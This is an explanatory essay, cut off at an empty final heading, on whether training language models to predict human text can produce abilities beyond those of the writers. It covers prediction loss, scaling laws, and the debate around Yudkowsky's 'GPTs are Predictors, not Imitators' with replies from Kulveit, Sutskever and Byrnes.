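# Why predicting human text requires more than imitating the humans who wrote it

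## What a language model is trained to do

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Developers build one from a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They run the network over an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to what actually comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all first trained this way.

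People disagree about whether this training can produce a system more capable than the people who wrote the text. Some argue that predicting what people wrote can take more skill than writing it. Others reply that real models, which are limited in size and data, mostly learn methods already present in the text.

### Tokens and the loss

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. This lets a single model handle every human language as well as formulae and computer code, as Arora and Goyal (2023) note in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens. At each position in a text, it assigns every token a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. For simplicity, the examples below use whole words.

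Suppose a document contains the words "She put the kettle on and made a cup of tea", and the model has to predict "tea" from the words before it. If the model gave "tea" a probability of 1/2, its loss is 1 bit. At 1/4 the loss is 2 bits, and at 1/1000 it is about 10 bits. In general, the loss is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to the true next word, so each halving of q adds one bit. The loss is zero if q is 1, and infinite if q is 0, which happens when the model completely rules out a word that then appears.

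The average of this quantity over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Training lowers it by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. There is so much training text that a model is often trained on each piece only once or a few times. According to Arora and Goyal, by the end of training the loss on text not used in training is almost the same as the loss on the training text. Memorising documents therefore cannot fully explain a low loss.

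Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely options. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 15.6 bits. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured a perplexity of about 29 for GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters, and about 12.5 for GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion. These correspond to losses of 4.9 and 3.6 bits per token. The error bars are wide (±11 and ±4 in perplexity), but even the smaller model narrowed 50,000 options down to the equivalent of a few dozen. People did worse at the same task.

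### The loss that no model can remove

No model gets the loss to zero, because the words so far rarely determine the next one. Suppose that across all the documents containing the kettle sentence, "tea" follows half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time and "cocoa" a quarter of the time. A model with exactly these probabilities loses 1 bit on half the documents and 2 bits on the rest, an average of 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the next word. A second model that swaps the probabilities of "tea" and "cocoa", giving 1/4 to "tea", 1/4 to "coffee" and 1/2 to "cocoa", loses 1.75 bits on average. The additional 0.25 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

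The same split works for any model. Write p(w) for the true probability of each word w and q(w) for the model's:

expected loss = Σ p(w) log₂ [1/q(w)] = Σ p(w) log₂ [1/p(w)] + Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy, which training cannot change because it does not contain q. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the entropy is exactly the loss of the best possible predictor. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states that if training goes well, the model's probabilities converge on the true ones and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Even with unlimited data, computing power and model size, the best predictor matches the true distribution but still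 has some loss.

The true distribution in that formula describes what people wrote, and its entropy measures how uncertain the next word is given the preceding text. No term in the formula measures how well a person could have guessed that word.

The floor also depends on how much text the model has to go on. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) treats the minimum loss as a property of the language and the length of the visible context, whatever the model. On average, extra context can lower the entropy but never raise it. If an earlier page says that the woman with the kettle has given up caffeine, cocoa becomes much more likely, so some of the apparent randomness in the short extract came from missing context.

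*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that introduced a model called Chinchilla, offers an estimate of the floor. The study fitted a curve to the final losses of its training runs, which covered more than 400 models by the count in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026):

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the cost of finite size, the third the cost of finite training, and the 1.69 should correspond to the entropy of natural text. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a total of about 1.94, so the floor makes up some 87% of the loss. (Papers of this kind usually take natural logarithms. If this one does, the floor is about 2.4 bits.)

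The 1.69 is extrapolated from a fitted curve and is not a constant of English. Arora and Goyal, who reprint the law with 1.61, point out that the value depends on the tokenizer. They also stress that nobody can tell from the text alone how much of a model's loss on a particular word was avoidable.

Most of the loss is an irreducible floor, so a small improvement in the total can reflect a large reduction in the gap above it. Increasing both model size and data tenfold cuts the gap roughly in half but barely changes the total. Arora and Goyal illustrate what the gap contains with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability, as models did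 around 2016, incurs one bit of avoidable loss. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, so to remove that bit the model needs some knowledge of demonstrations and of what city councils worry about. Ordinary text doesn't usually include a question about who "they" were, but Arora and Goyal assume, plausibly, that this sort of misunderstanding also makes the model worse at predicting nearby words.

### Predicting and imitating

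In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected to the common description of this training as teaching a model to imitate people. He argued that prediction is harder than imitation. An imitator only has to produce output that could pass as real, while a predictor does better the more probability it gave to the text that somebody actually wrote.

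The standard example of an imitator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two networks. One turns random noise into output such as an image of a face. The other receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training improves the second network's estimates while also training the first to produce images that the second rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The first network never has to calculate how probable a particular real face was, and *Generative Adversarial Nets* lists the lack of any explicit probability among the method's disadvantages.

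An imitator in the kettle example could write "tea" every time, and each sentence would be plausible on its own. But a predictor that did the same would give "coffee" and "cocoa" zero probability, so its loss would be infinite on half the documents.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, expressed the difference mathematically, with P as the real distribution of text and Q as the model's. Training on prediction minimises KL(P‖Q), which averages over real text and penalises the model for giving too little probability to things people write. Huszár argued that passing a Turing test means minimising KL(Q‖P), which averages over the model's own output and penalises it for writing things people wouldn't. The always-tea policy scores infinity on the first measure and 1 bit on the second. A model too small to match P exactly will therefore make different errors under each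 measure. The predictor covers the whole range of human text but gives some probability to text nobody would write, while the imitator keeps to the most common kinds and drops the rest. Huszár placed GAN training somewhere between the two.

With unlimited capacity the difference in outcome disappears. Both of Huszár's measures reach zero only when Q equals P, and Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the ideal GAN also reproduces the full distribution of its data. Short of that ideal, success at one job says little about success at the other. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, gave an example in each direction. They wrote about images, but the reasoning carries over to text:

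- A program that stores its training examples and replays them produces perfectly convincing output, and does very badly at predicting anything new.
- A program that uses an excellent model 1% of the time and emits noise otherwise produces mostly rubbish. Its loss on a whole document, however, is at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, worse than the excellent model's. Over a thousand tokens that is less than 0.007 bits per token.

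Researchers did try GANs on text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) found that models trained on plain prediction balanced quality and variety better than GANs did. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap, but its GANs did not clearly outperform models trained on prediction. Today's large language models descend from the models trained on prediction.

### How a predictor writes

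A predictor outputs probabilities, and a program turns them into text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. This works because the probability of a whole passage is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end (the chain rule of probability). Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that sampling from a perfect next-token predictor would therefore produce each passage exactly as often as it occurs in the real distribution of text. This holds even for text that its human authors planned far in advance.

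Real models fall short of this, and sampling creates a problem that doesn't arise in training. During training the model always predicts from the true preceding text, but when it writes, it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token passage has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this familiar argument proves less than it seems to, because a model could have learned to predict very well and still make mistakes while writing, and a checking procedure might catch a mistake and backtrack.

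The person running the model can also change how closely the writing follows the predictions by setting the sampling temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, tea, coffee and cocoa keep their probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. At 0.5 they become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. As the temperature approaches zero, the model writes "tea" every time, which is the imitator's safe policy again. *Language GANs Falling Short* reports that low temperatures give less varied text of higher quality. Temperatures above 1 make the output more random. So a model at low temperature departs from the frequencies in its training text, even if its predictions match them perfectly.

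### Pretraining and post-training

The training described above is pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples they have chosen, on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and on rewards for success at tasks such as writing a program that runs correctly. Training on chosen examples can still use the prediction loss. Training on ratings and rewards instead scores what the model writes, so it doesn't need human text as a target.

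The assistants that people use in 2026 have been through both pretraining and post-training. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* discusses a debate over how much post-training matters, in which some commenters treat fine-tuning and RLHF as extra layers on a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. The argument about predictors and imitators concerns pretraining, so an assistant that outperforms experts is weak evidence for either side unless someone can show which stage the ability came from. The question still seems relevant because post-training starts from whatever abilities the base model already has, although one reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay concluded that it no longer mattered in practice by 2024, given how much synthetic data and RLHF developers were adding.

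*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes a common argument for a human ceiling on those abilities: people wrote the training text, so the smartest of them will tend to set the limit of what the model can become. This argument confused the paper's own author for a long time. Yudkowsky set out to rebut a similar version, which adds that a model would have no use for abilities humans lack if its task is to imitate humans.

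## The case that predicting text takes more than writing it

Yudkowsky posted *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on 8 April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of every text on the internet. He thought this job could require more intelligence than even the smartest of the writers had, and most of the essay gives examples in which the writer had something that a predictor lacks.

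### Lists in reverse order

The opening example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. One line might read "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list picked 89 and 97 first and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. A predictor gets 8633 and has to give a high probability to 89. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, and 89 is the 24th. After that, 97 follows from a single division, so nearly all the difficulty is in predicting the middle number. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer still does the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Yudkowsky accepted that GPT models would fail at this for primes of any substantial size. He argued that there is no law that a predictor only needs to be as intelligent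 as the generator, meaning whatever produced the text.

The same goes for cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The hash is quick to compute, but for a well-designed function nobody knows a faster way to recover the text than trying one input after another. Yudkowsky imagined a list in which each hash comes before the text that produced it.

Suppose a text is a list of hashes, each followed by the password that produced it, and each password is eight random lowercase letters. To write one line, a program picks eight letters, runs the hash function once, and prints the hash in front of the password. A predictor that receives the hash has to run the function on one candidate after another until the output matches. There are 26⁸ possible passwords, or about 2.1 × 10¹¹, so the search takes about 10¹¹ attempts on average and twice as many at worst.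 At a billion attempts per second, the full search takes three and a half minutes. If the passwords had 16 letters, the program would have to pick only eight more letters per line, but the full search would take 1.4 million years.

The order of the password and its hash matters. If the password came first, even a perfect predictor would lose 37.6 bits on it, because nothing earlier on the line gives any information about its letters. It would then lose nothing on the hash, which it could compute. With the hash first, only one password fits, so the entropy of the password given the preceding text is zero. The perfect predictor still loses 37.6 bits in total, but it loses them on the hash. A predictor that can't do the search still loses 37.6 bits on the password, but those bits now count as KL divergence, so a better predictor could remove them.

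An imitator doesn't have this problem. Even if the judging network in a GAN had learned to compute hashes and checked every pair, the other network could pass by choosing a password, hashing it and presenting the hash before the password. One reader of the essay reported that skilled engineers at Google had argued that such models could not exceed human ability, but conceded when they heard this example.

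### Text that records what happened

People rarely write lists of hashes, but Yudkowsky's next examples are more ordinary: the results section of a scientific paper and a news story. A scientist who writes that a drug had no effect has seen the measurements, while a predictor must assign a probability to each possible result using only the introduction and the description of the method. A reporter writes about events after they happen, but Yudkowsky suggested that perhaps no human would be smart enough to predict what happened next.

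*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a medical example. On the third day in hospital a patient becomes confused and develops tremors, and the report continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor only has to copy the laboratory result, but a model has to predict it. Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%. It loses 0.5 bits if the next word is "elevated" and 2.3 bits if it is "normal". In the example the word is "normal", so training adjusts the parameters to make that word more probable. Over a great many reports, these adjustments favour whatever calculations distinguish patients with high ammonia from patients without it.

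*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a restatement from mid-2026, goes further by making the disease new to medicine. Doctors who don't understand it write down that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever, and they do the same for the next patient. A weak model can fill in "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict more accurately which patients will get a fever and which medicine will help them, a model eventually needs something that functions as a theory of the disease. None of the doctors has such a theory, so the model can't have copied it from them.

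Medical records are a better example than hashes in one respect: many patients have the same disease, so each record helps with the next, whereas solving one hash doesn't help with another. But they are less clear-cut, because exactly one password fits a given hash, while a patient's notes may leave the outcome open. Some of the loss is then entropy that no predictor could remove. Similarly, extra intelligence wouldn't help predict last night's lottery numbers in a news report. The examples from medicine, science and news make it likely that a predictor could gain a lot by understanding the world better than the writers did, but they don't show how much.

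### Mistakes, drafts and invented words

People also make errors when they write. Suppose a pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 54. The pupil only had to misremember the answer. A predictor does best if it estimates how likely this pupil is to slip at this point and gives 54 more probability than other wrong answers. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who plays you and guesses which errors you will make. She can guess correctly without being as error-prone as you are.

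Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who criticised the essay in a long comment, found this example less convincing. He divided errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the faulty reasoning behind it, which takes no more intelligence than the writer had. He thought predicting random errors was more like predicting lottery numbers. That leaves the actress with less to do than Yudkowsky's analogy suggests, though she still has to work out what kind of person she is playing.

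Writers also have time to plan and revise. A person can spend an hour on the words for a rap battle, choosing the rhyme first, building the line towards it, and throwing away the attempts that fail. A GPT model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky put at 200 steps, or however many GPT-4 had. Kulveit replied that people can rap on the spot too. That is true, but it hardly applies to a mathematical proof or a contract that took a week to write. Comparing an hour with 200 steps still somewhat understates what the model has to work with, because it makes a new pass for every token and can use all the polished text so far. But it doesn't have the writer's plan, notes or deleted drafts.

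Yudkowsky's last example is perhaps the simplest. Somebody asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Anything you said would have counted as human output, but the predictor has to give a probability to the word you chose. If it treated "mongo" as five random letters, its loss would be 23.5 bits. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had heard the first three words, and perhaps read your whole social media history, and gave "mongo" a probability of 20%, which reduces the loss to 2.3 bits. Such a mind could imitate you very well, but that wouldn't mean it was only as smart as you.

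He added that he wasn't claiming GPTs were at this level. Kulveit thought the example put readers "in the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods", well beyond superintelligence, and that a system with limited computing power would be unlikely to use it on lists of random words. Both can be right, because the "mongo" example shows how far above human ability the task extends but doesn't show where an actual model will stop.

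### Sutskever's version

Yudkowsky credited the general idea to Ilya Sutskever, who was then chief scientist of OpenAI: learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Sutskever had explained it himself on 15 March 2023, the day after the release of GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world". On the surface a network only learns statistical correlations, he said, but to compress them really well it has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text, including people's hopes, motivations and situations. (Compression and prediction are the same problem here, because a word with probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits to store.)

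He illustrated this with a detective novel. On the last page the detective says "the murderer is", and the model has to predict the name. The novelist picked the murderer first and then planted the clues, so the reader has to work backwards from the clues to the murderer, as with a hash. If there are six equally likely suspects, guessing blindly gives a loss of 2.6 bits, and solving the case brings the loss close to zero. Unlike a hash, though, a good detective novel is one an attentive person can solve, so the example shows that prediction can require reasoning, but not that it requires more reasoning than people can do.

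The reveal also comes only once per book, and 2.6 bits is a tiny part of a loss that runs to hundreds of thousands of bits over a whole novel. Sutskever's argument depends little on that one word, because he claimed that understanding improves as prediction improves across the text. A model that keeps track of motives and alibis should also predict many earlier sentences slightly better.

Another of his examples is that networks trained only on text can identify red as closer to orange than to blue, even though they have never received an image. He said that information about the visual world leaks into text slowly, but there is a lot of text. The example supports the idea that a predictor can recover facts behind the text. But the hidden cause here is something every sighted writer already knows, so the example leaves open whether a predictor can recover facts that the writers didn't know.

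Later that month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case for a human ceiling to Sutskever, who rejected it. Sutskever said that if the base network is smart enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he argued that a network that has learned how ordinary people's thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to their behaviour could probably extrapolate to one, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

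Sutskever's argument differs from Yudkowsky's. When a model predicts a password from its hash, the correct answer is in the training data and the loss rewards the model for finding it. Sutskever's imaginary genius wrote none of the training data, so the loss never corrects a wrong guess about what the genius would say. His argument therefore depends on the model generalising well beyond its examples. In Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still described the training data as the whole world projected by people onto text, but he also said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". If he is right, his argument looks weaker than it did in 2023, but Yudkowsky's is unaffected because predicting a password from its hash is as hard as it was before.

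### Three claims

People use these examples to argue for three separate conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The claim about the task is that human ability doesn't limit how well human text can be predicted. One defender of the essay put it in terms of training: after a model reaches roughly human abilities, further improvements still lower its loss, so training still pushes towards them. The lists of primes and hashes are nearly enough to establish this on their own, assuming that these functions are as hard to reverse as cryptographers believe. The medical and scientific examples extend it to text that people write every day. The claim is fairly modest because, as another commenter pointed out, practically no task tops out at human ability, including playing chess and computing digits of pi. People mistakenly think predicting text is different because humans wrote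 all the answers.

The claim about training is that real training produces abilities beyond those of the writers. The prime and hash examples don't support this claim. If anything, they count against it, because the loss would reward a superhuman ability that Yudkowsky himself didn't expect GPT models to acquire. Part of the problem is that half a method for reversing a hash doesn't improve predictions, so training doesn't reward small steps toward a full method. Medicine is a better example, because a slightly better understanding of a disease gives slightly better predictions. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book asserts that after enough training a model diagnoses some conditions better than most doctors, but this claim about benchmarks needs evidence that the ability came from predicting text.

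If Anyone Builds It also cites AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning from human games and from many games against itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and surpassed the best human players after three days. These results show that machine learning isn't confined to human methods. They are weak evidence about pretraining, because a program that plays against itself is rewarded for winning, while a language model in pretraining is rewarded for matching what somebody wrote. The same page acknowledges that nobody knows whether language models will learn enough to automate scientific progress. It argues only that human training text isn't a fundamental limit, which is again a claim about the task.

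The claim about minds is that the trained predictor does not think as humans do. Yudkowsky discussed it near the end of the essay, using the word "mongo" as an example. Identifying the speaker precisely enough to predict that word seemed to him noticeably harder than saying it. He therefore guessed that the predictor would not work mostly by simulating a person, with some simpler process choosing which person to simulate. He compared this with predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which doesn't involve having a general ability to behave like any handaxe and then deciding which one to be.

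In the closing lines he argued that GPTs are trained on a task that is different from being human and harder, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking the way humans do. The essay's examples don't support the claim about how GPTs think, because they describe what a nearly perfect predictor would need. A model that falls well short of perfection might owe most of its performance to methods it learned from human text. Even the handaxe comparison is weaker than it looks, because a predictor can borrow a writer's reasoning, while a handaxe has none to borrow.

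A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused it of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a safer one under attack. The title states that GPTs are predictors, but the essay only establishes that their training task is a prediction task. The reviewer added that if the conclusion is about a different way of thinking, whether the task is different matters much more than whether it is harder. This seems right, since factoring a ten-digit number is harder than factoring a four-digit one, but the same method works for both.

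### Whether the task is "harder than being an actual human"

The most disputed sentence was Yudkowsky's statement that GPTs' training task is harder than being an actual human, which he called "naked mathematical truth." Kulveit agreed that next-word prediction isn't limited to human-level intelligence, but objected that Yudkowsky was comparing two unlike things.

He began with the brain, which works partly to reduce errors in its predictions of what the senses will report. He argued that, with unlimited resources, perfectly predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in a human retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, because either would take an understanding of everything in the observable universe that can be understood. For example, a friend of his worked on the data behind the detection of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. To anticipate those data,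 the friend's brain needed a model of a very large number of particle collisions and of the detectors and computers that recorded them.

Kulveit added that a meaningful comparison must specify how well each task has to be done. One could compare predicting sensory input well enough to live as a typical human with predicting text as well as GPT-4 does. Neither task then ranks clearly above the other, because people and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's. Failing at another system's task also doesn't make a system inferior. A phone, for example, can store a random 50,000-digit number that a person couldn't remember. Kulveit thought the real differences between people and GPTs were the data they predict, the way they are built, and the limits on their resources.

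*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay that Kulveit cited, adds that GPT and animals differ in how they can reduce prediction error. GPT does so by improving its model of the text, which is only the perception half of a feedback loop. Animals can also act, for instance by moving out of the cold instead of predicting that they will feel it.

The comparison with brains came up again in April 2026, in Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He drew on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by trying to predict what it will sense next. Knowing about tigers helps someone facing one predict its pounce, and on this theory that is how the brain comes to learn about tigers. Alexander was arguing against people who dismiss AI systems as mere next-token predictors, so his target was nearly the opposite of Kulveit's.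 But if the theory is broadly correct, it supports Kulveit on the narrow point that having prediction as a training task doesn't by itself distinguish a language model from a person.

Yudkowsky replied that he meant being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He hadn't compared that task with every kind of work a brain could be seen as doing. He agreed that the tasks humans evolved to solve are not easier in principle than GPT's if both had to be solved perfectly, and he didn't think he had said otherwise. He said he was arguing against the argument that a model trained to imitate humans can't surpass them. He also confirmed another commenter's reading of "being a human" as being as good as humans actually are.

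Kulveit accepted that the argument Yudkowsky was attacking is wrong. He maintained that the disputed sentence reads naturally as a comparison between two tasks, and that this comparison doesn't justify the conclusion. Little substantive disagreement remained, because both men accepted the claim about the task. However, the clarification weakens the rest of the essay. If "harder than being an actual human" only means that human ability isn't enough for the task, we can't infer from it how a system will think when its own performance is also far from perfect.

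Another commenter illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring products of large primes. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program trained to play it isn't remarkable if it wins a third of its games, because it could do as well by choosing at random.

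## The case that models mostly learn to imitate

The encrypted game of rock paper scissors illustrates the main reply to Yudkowsky's essay. These critics accept that predicting human text requires more than imitating the humans who wrote it. But they deny that we can infer much from this about what a network of limited size will learn, and they expect such a network to learn mostly methods that people have already written down.

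"Imitate" has a looser meaning here than it had for GANs. A model trained only to predict may still succeed mostly by reproducing the ways people reason and write.

### Where a limited model gains most

Kulveit's main objection to the essay was that a real network has a fixed number of parameters and does a fixed amount of calculation per token. An ability that uses a lot of both has to lower the loss by more than the same resources would have lowered it elsewhere. Kulveit called this a problem of cognitive economy and thought people face it too. You can't learn much about people's abilities from their wish to predict the winning lottery numbers.

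The hash example shows how much more a model can gain by using its capacity on other text. Suppose, for illustration, that a hash followed by its eight-letter password appears once in every 10 million tokens. A model that reversed every hash would save 37.6 bits each time, or an average of 0.0000038 bits per token. The Chinchilla formula predicts that doubling Chinchilla from 70 to 140 billion parameters, with the same training text, would have lowered its loss by about 0.018, or 0.025 bits if the formula uses natural logarithms. That is more than 6,000 times the saving from the hashes. Adding 6 million parameters to the original 70 billion would have saved about as much as reversing every hash, and a part of the network that small could not come close to making 10¹¹ attempts per password.

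Rarity alone doesn't explain the result, though. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in brain-like AI safety, restated the case for imitation in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). One commenter there gave the Norwegian bakery Baker Brun, famous for its *skillingsbolle*, a cinnamon bun, as an example of the facts a model learns in pretraining. Chinchilla's training text would contain 140,000 of the imaginary hashes and surely far fewer mentions of that bun. Models still learn a great many such facts, because each takes up little room. Whether a model learns something depends on how many bits it saves relative to the resources it requires, and models would fail to learn to predict the hashes mainly because doing so requires too many resources.

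A defender of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* conceded to Kulveit that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. The defender relied only on the claim that the loss still rewards improvement past the human level. The hash budget shows that this reward can be far too small to matter.

Yudkowsky's side can also reply that rarer patterns matter more as models grow. Common patterns give a model its first big gains, and once it has learned them, rarer patterns make up more of what is left. By the Chinchilla formula, doubling the size of a 125-million-parameter model saves about 0.22 bits per token, nearly nine times as much as doubling Chinchilla does. A rare pattern that saves a fixed number of bits is therefore a nearly nine times larger share of the gain from doubling the larger model. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's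 *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, so many rare patterns must have become worth learning. The article describes little progress in scaling pretraining after that. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, and OpenAI quietly retired it.

Making models larger doesn't make the hashes worth learning. If we extend the formula far beyond any existing model, it takes about 37 more doublings from Chinchilla's size before a single doubling reduces the loss by as little as learning the hashes would.

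Byrnes describes another limit, which more training text wouldn't remove. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines training a network of the kind used for language models to predict every move of a program that is learning the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. The program starts by playing at random and becomes skilled over a million updates to its own parameters. An ideal predictor that considered every possible computer program would eventually find the learning program itself, but a real network can only find the closest match that its own parameters allow, and those parameters stay fixed after training. Byrnes doubts that a fixed network could reproduce the program's play as the program learns.

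Byrnes draws the same distinction for people. A language model can imitate "Joe today", or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the process that changes Joe during the month, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a new field. He accepts that a network can imitate a small number of parameter updates while it reads its input, so the disagreement is about how much learning a network can imitate.

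If Byrnes is right, a finished model falls short of the people who wrote its training text in one important respect. But his argument is about what the model can work out while people are using it. It doesn't rule out that the model learns something during training that the writers missed, because gradient descent is also a learning process, and it changes the parameters over many steps.

### Predicting people's mistakes

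Kulveit's division of errors into systematic and random ones also follows from how much a predictor has to learn to predict them. Some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, so they write 52 − 38 = 26. A predictor that has seen a few of one child's sums could store a long list of wrong answers or develop a theory of how children misunderstand borrowing, but subtracting the way the child does is much simpler. For 71 − 46, this gives 35, which is what the child will write.

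Now suppose another child knows the correct method but slips on one answer in 50, with nothing on the page to show which one. The best a predictor can do is give the right answer a probability of 98%, which leaves an average loss of about 0.14 bits per answer. Reducing that loss would require modelling how tired the child was or what was going on in the classroom. That is a lot of modelling for a gain of at most 0.14 bits per answer.

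Even when the child's error is systematic, the predictor still has to do more than the child. The child uses one way of subtracting, while the predictor needs the correct method, several faulty ones, and some way to tell from the earlier sums which of them this child uses. Copying is easy by comparison, as it is for Yudkowsky's actress.

Errors that look random to the person making them can have a pattern too. A finger that misses "e" usually lands on "w" or "r", so a predictor that has learned the keyboard layout will do better than one that expects every letter equally. But a good teacher could make all of these predictions, so the examples show only that a predictor needs to know more than the child, not more than any person does.

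### Methods already on the page

People often write down how they reached an answer. A textbook might show 17 × 24 worked out as 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. A model has to do the whole calculation at once to predict "408" straight after "17 × 24 =", but it can predict the worked version one easy step at a time, and in doing so it learns a method that works on other numbers. The internet is full of proofs, computer programs, legal arguments and people thinking aloud, so a model can learn many clever procedures without having to invent them.

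The commenter who proposed the encrypted game also suggested a way to test how much a model depends on these procedures. The model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the forecast reached through that reasoning is better, some of the model's ability comes from repeating human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons whether a model or a person follows them.

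The commenter expected each method to do better in some ways, because a model also absorbs a lot of unstated knowledge about how news stories turn out. But they thought copying human steps was the most useful way to apply a model to most economically valuable work. Kulveit also expected a mixture in GPT-4, with some algorithms present because they help with prediction and others because human text already reflects them.

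Byrnes found some evidence in mathematics. Replying to comments on his 2026 post, he asked readers to imagine a teenager in her first number theory class who is shown the notes she will write years later as an expert. She wouldn't understand them, even the parts in ordinary words. But mathematicians can usually follow a language model's proof with concepts they already know or can find in a textbook. Byrnes contrasted this with AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go.

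This is decent evidence that language models haven't built up a mathematics of their own, but it doesn't show that they only repeat human methods. Another commenter pointed out that mathematical discoveries often consist of a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones, and a proof like that would be readable whoever found it. Byrnes acknowledged that, as far as he knew, the developers hadn't released the model's reasoning for some of the results, so mathematicians were still puzzled about how it had reached the answer. The models had also been through post-training, so it's hard to say what pretraining contributed.

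A more general reply to this argument is that a lot of text gives the result without the work. A hospital report gives the ammonia level but not the chemistry in the patient's liver, and the record of a chess game lists the moves but not the players' reasons. To predict the result, the model has to learn a method from elsewhere or find one itself.

A model can also surpass any individual writer by copying, because it has everybody to copy from. Kulveit accepted this and called GPT-4 "width superhuman". He compared it to Amazon's recommendation system, which can suggest products to a hundred million customers better than any one person could. But someone who studied a single customer in detail would probably do better for that customer. Similarly, he thought humanity could beat GPT-4 at predicting text if everyone were assigned one other person to study.

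### Abilities that give no partial credit

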